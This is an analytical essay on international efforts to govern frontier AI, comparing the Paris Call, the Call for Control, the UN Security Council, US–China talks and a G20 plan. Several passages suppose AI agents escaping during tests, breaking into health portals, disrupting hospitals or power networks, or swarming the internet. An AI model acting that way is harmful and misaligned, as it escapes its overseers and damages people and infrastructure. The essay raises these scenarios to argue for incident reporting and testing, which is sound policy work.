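Governments made one fairly firm promise of their own, which was to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone can check whether a government has opened such a channel. They promised less on damages, where they "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

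The third commitment is the weakest. The signatories say they are committed to early warning but agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They assign no government or organisation to do this and set no deadline.

In the Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the official version from the Prime Minister of Canada omits the word. The passage is in the introduction and creates no duty either way. Still, verification is what sceptics most want, and the signatories should at least agree on whether the text includes it.

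### Who signed and who only attended

The Canadian list of 9 November had six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. A day later the Dutch government listed nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Four of these were G7 members, up from two on the Canadian list.

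The Dutch list has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI of Japan is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, so its status is unclear. Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian, although neither country is on either list.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Every other government that the Élysée named as a participant is on the Dutch list. Neither list includes xAI or any Chinese developer. China, Google and Meta had not signed by 12 November either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of September 2026, so it does not object to voluntary promises in general.

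The companies' signatures partly make up for the US government's absence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises to foreign governments that their own government would not make. But an American company can keep such a promise only as long as American officials let it. Two months earlier, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their newest models back from Britain's testing institute, and the Paris Call would not prevent another such request.

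### The critics, and what Macron claims

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French presidency also announced no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

CeSIA (2025) promoted a global appeal, announced at the United Nations, for governments to agree on enforceable "red lines", or things no AI system may do, by the end of 2026. Its supporters argued that separate national efforts can't manage a technology without borders. The Paris Call came about seven weeks before the deadline and contains no red lines.

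Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the declaration's content. He told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it will fail without regulators to follow it up, and pointed to the families in Tumbler Ridge as people who know the limits of voluntary standards. Canada should also object if Cohere breaks its promises, but that will be harder because Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion public investment in the company shortly before the signing.

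In an interview published on the day of the signing, Macron said France was creating "the beginning" of regulation for frontier AI and would push the Americans, Canadians and others to follow European rules, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). A defender of the declaration would probably give CeSIA much the same answer, though Macron was not responding to CeSIA. He also said that companies would accept, in principle, an audit and certification of models before children use them, under a separate charter. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to stricter checks for children's products than for models that might help someone build a weapon.

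Of CeSIA's two complaints, the lack of enforcement probably matters more than the lack of a shared limit. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own limit, and a shared one would end that. But several companies have weakened their pledges to pause and faced no penalty, so a shared limit would probably do little unless someone could enforce it. The Paris signatories could therefore make more progress by giving a regulator the power to check whether companies keep their existing promises than by negotiating stricter ones.

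### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The drafters in Paris cited several earlier efforts, including a statement that Finland and Norway had launched seven weeks before. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and lists its first 22 signatories, who include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

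The leaders asked for action at three levels:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region get expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems pass a threshold of capability.

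António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea of exploring an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). But the leaders did not define the thresholds, and their statement does not create the institution or require testing.

In September the leaders wanted testing to be "mandatory", while in the Paris text developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". Much of the difference is probably because no company signed the September statement and about ten signed the Paris one. A government can ask for more when developers don't have to sign, but it then needs another way to make them comply.

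Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, and the two lists together cover 24 countries. Every G7 member except Italy and the United States has signed at least one, which shows that American allies broadly support outside testing and incident reporting, and that their main problem is the US government.

### The UN Security Council

A binding Security Council decision would have far more legal force than any declaration. On 23 September 2026 France convened a council meeting on AI, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, briefed the members. The council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

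According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Amodei suggested starting with "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest measure to agree on, but it might change little. Most countries have already renounced biological weapons, however they are made, under a 1970s convention that has no inspectors. A new ban would add something if it obliged governments to require developers to block requests for help making these weapons and to let outsiders test whether they do.

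Delangue, whose company had suffered the July attack, asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. Unlike Amodei, he thinks the main danger is unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. His company hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But the view matters for the choice of forum, because an agreement that lets only a few rich countries use the best defensive models could leave the others easier to attack.

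The members disagreed on what to do. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology that people don't yet fully understand, as 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reported.

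Kratsios's argument has some force against detailed technical rules, which could require the wrong tests for years. It is much weaker against incident reports. Not understanding these systems well is a reason to collect reports, because people would understand the systems better if governments heard about more of their failures.

The United States can veto any binding decision, and President Trump had rejected global control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly the day before. For now, the council is therefore useful mainly as a place for governments to state their positions publicly. It could matter more after a disaster, because its members could act within days if the United States and China agreed.

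### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, met in Washington on 24 September, the day after the council's meeting. Arab News reported that before the two leaders met, their officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

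On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The different names suggest that the two governments agreed to hold talks before agreeing on what the talks would cover.

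The US and Chinese governments can do more than any others about frontier models, because between them they host most of the leading developers and can give those developers orders. They also have a strong reason to warn each other. If an American company's agents escaped during a test and began shutting down a Chinese power network, Chinese commanders might think the US military had attacked. A call from Washington with technical details they could check might prevent a military response.

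The weakness is that nobody else can see what the two sides do. Companies sign nothing, and a third country has no right to the warnings that pass through the channel, even if its hospitals are the next target. The two governments could also make deals that suit them both, such as keeping quiet about each other's embarrassing incidents.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits, each with a different host. In November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park on the need to work together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, a commentary on the 2025 summit, Olson credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with specific promises from large companies on testing.

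The Paris summit of February 2025 replaced "safety" with "action" in its title, which CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes as a shift towards getting people to use AI. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries behind the final statement on the day, including China and India, but this wider support did not produce a stronger text. The United States and Britain refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text was too unclear about global governance.

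The next summit, with "impact" in its title, took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Before it had produced any results, an article reposted by TV BUS as *Frente a los riesgos, volver a poner la seguridad* argued that the programme treated regulation as a brake on innovation and said too little about safety. Its signatories campaign for stricter rules and could be expected to say this, but the change in the summits' titles supports them.

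These summits have had two advantages: China attended, and companies sometimes made promises in time for them. But each host can change the agenda, and no permanent staff follow up on the previous year's promises. The deadline set at Seoul for safety frameworks fell at the Paris summit, where the hosts were more interested in investment, so a company that had published nothing could attend with little embarrassment.

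### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham wants leaders to ratify an AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency that year. Burnham is due to outline his ideas at the G20 summit in Florida in December 2026, according to The National.

The G20 cannot "ratify" an agreement as a body. It has no treaty of its own, and its leaders normally issue political statements by consensus. If Burnham wants a treaty, governments will have to negotiate a separate one, and each country will have to approve it under its own constitution. Even a leaders' statement would need every member to accept the wording, including the United States, which has argued that the G20 should not build anything to govern AI.

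The National describes a third option, in which Britain would assemble a regulatory "coalition of the willing" during its presidency. Members that objected could stay out instead of blocking the text. Eight of the 19 countries in the G20 have already signed the Paris Call or the Call for Control: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. Von der Leyen signed the Call for Control for the European Commission. Britain would therefore start with a respectable group, but it would lack the United States, China and India, whose membership is much of the reason for using the G20.

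The Manchester summit may also come too late. In September 2026 Amodei feared that a swarm of agents capable of taking over much of the internet could appear within 6 to 12 months. Even 12 months would end two months before the summit. He may well be wrong about the timing, but a government that takes the danger seriously shouldn't wait until then to arrange something as simple as an emergency telephone number. Britain could ask willing members to name their contacts in early 2027, run a few unannounced drills, and bring the results to the summit. Leaders could then extend a working system, which is usually easier than approving one that exists only on paper.

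### The forums side by side

China is not a G7 member and was not among the guests that the G7 Information Centre (2026) listed for Evian, so the table counts the G7 as a forum without it.

| Forum | Who is present | Do companies sign? | Is China included? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven governments and the EU | They can report under the code | No | Published texts and company reports |
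| Paris Call | Nine governments by 10 November 2026 | Yes | No | The promised repository and whistleblower channels, once they exist |
| Call for Control | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Whether governments pass rules on testing |
| UN Security Council | Fifteen states | No, but executives can speak | Yes, with a veto | Speeches, votes and any resolution |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | No | Yes | Only what the two choose to announce |
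| AI summits | Varies with the host | At Seoul | Usually | Companies' published frameworks |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | The leaders' statement and later national laws |

No forum in the table binds the United States, China and the main developers to one text that outsiders can verify. The US–China dialogue includes the governments with the most power over developers, but the public can see very little of it. The Paris Call is much more open but includes neither government. A country that wants a guardrail has to decide which of these gaps would hurt it most.

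### One demand in three forums

Take the demand for notice of serious incidents. A government such as Australia's might want this:

> A developer that learns its AI system has entered someone else's computers without permission must tell the victim and the victim's government within 24 hours.

Negotiators in each forum would change that sentence to suit the governments in the room. The versions below are illustrative.

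In the G7, a government can't bind companies directly, so the members would promise to press the developers on their own territory:

> Each member will ask developers based in its territory to notify victims and their governments within 24 hours, and will pass serious warnings to the other members.

This could reach OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 24-hour deadline might be dropped, because the United States declined to join a much vaguer commitment in the autumn. American negotiators would probably want to replace "ask" with "encourage" and "within 24 hours" with "promptly". A company that took 29 days could then argue that it had acted promptly under the circumstances.

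The G20 would have to satisfy China, Russia and India as well. Several members would worry about revealing a failure in a military or state laboratory, so the text might become:

> Members recognise the importance of timely and voluntary exchange of information on major AI incidents, in accordance with national law.

More countries would accept this sentence, but it would not require any of them to act. It no longer mentions the developer or a deadline. It could still be useful if the members attached a common reporting form and a list of contacts, so that officials who want to share a warning would know how.

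In the US–China channel, the two governments could be more precise, because each has something to fear from the other's silence:

> Each government will inform the other at once if an AI system developed in its territory is out of control and may be attacking the other's vital services.

The demand here is stricter but covers far fewer incidents. It also depends on domestic rules, because the US government can't warn China immediately if an American company waits a month before reporting an incident.

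| Incident | G7 version | G20 version | US–China version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent reads files in an Australian health portal | Covered | Optional | Too small, and Australia has no part in the channel |
| A Chinese agent disrupts a Canadian hospital | No duty on the Chinese developer | Optional | Canada has no part in the channel |
| An American agent disrupts a Chinese power network | Only if members extend notice to victims in China | Optional | Covered |

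The second case is the hardest for Canada. The G7 version doesn't reach the developer, the G20 version leaves the choice to Beijing, and the US–China version covers only those two countries. Canada could ask Washington to pass on any warning it receives from China about an ally. It could also ask China directly for a similar channel, without waiting for any larger group to agree.

If all three versions used the same definition of an incident and the same severity grades, a company could write a single report, and governments could send it through whichever channels applied. Agreeing on these shared terms doesn't require settling the argument over global governance first.

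### Starting with allies

A group of allies might begin with something like the standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026. The US government would back it and developers would pay for it, on the model of the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for tests up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Once the tests had been shown to work, every frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States, wherever its developer was based.

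Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei instead wanted a government agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Either version has an advantage over a global treaty, because countries with large markets can press a foreign developer without having to persuade its government. If the European Union, Japan and Britain adopted the same tests, a Chinese company that wanted to sell to their banks would have to take those tests.

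Allies can also share more information. To repair a dangerous flaw quickly, governments need to know exactly how an agent broke in, and few would give China those details before the flaw was fixed. Seven or ten governments with a record of sharing intelligence can try out a reporting system, correct its mistakes and admit others later, as the Financial Action Task Force did.

Control over market access gives limited leverage, though, and TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how his body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Several of them give their weights away, so they would lose little from a ban on sales, and criminals could still download the models. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from giving many people access to AI, which is nearly the opposite of the American approach. He is unlikely to accept a test that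 a US-backed body designs to keep some models off the market.

Starting with allies also assumes that the United States will take part. It stayed out of both the Paris Call and Le Hénanff's high-level group, so the first members may be countries with few leading developers.

### Including China from the start

Trump argues that strict rules would let China catch up. An agreement that bound both countries would weaken that argument, but one that bound only American companies and their allies would strengthen it. Xi spoke of human control in September, and Fu Cong asked the Security Council for emergency response mechanisms. Another government could respond by proposing a specific mechanism and seeing whether China accepts it.

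Rules that China helps to write may also last longer. If the allies finish a standard before inviting Beijing to sign, Chinese officials can present it as an American attempt to hold Chinese companies back, as a state newspaper did with Amodei's call for a slower pace.

China's record gives reason for caution. It signed general declarations at Bletchley and Paris, but its companies were slow to publish the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. Some Western companies were slow too, but outsiders have fewer ways to press a Chinese company. They can't count on Chinese courts, newspapers or employees to reveal a broken promise. A text that China accepts may also be so general that American companies can use it as an excuse to do less.

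Promises about models that anyone can download are somewhat easier to verify than others. Foreign testing institutes can download many Chinese models and check whether the models help users make biological weapons. If China agreed that its developers would prevent this, other governments could test whether they had without entering a Chinese laboratory. They could not check in the same way how a company trains its next model or what its AI agents do inside its own network.

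Whether governments should start with allies or include China from the start therefore depends on the demand. They should include China from the start in agreements to give notice of a runaway agent and to ban helping people make biological weapons, because each side gains even if it distrusts the other, and because excluding China would leave out some of the likeliest sources of harm. They should begin with allies when sharing unrepaired flaws, the details of safeguards and access to restricted models, since a careless or hostile partner could use these to do damage. Pre-release testing falls between these cases. Allies could develop the methods now and publish those that would not help an attacker, so that Chinese institutes can use the same methods without first joining a coalition.
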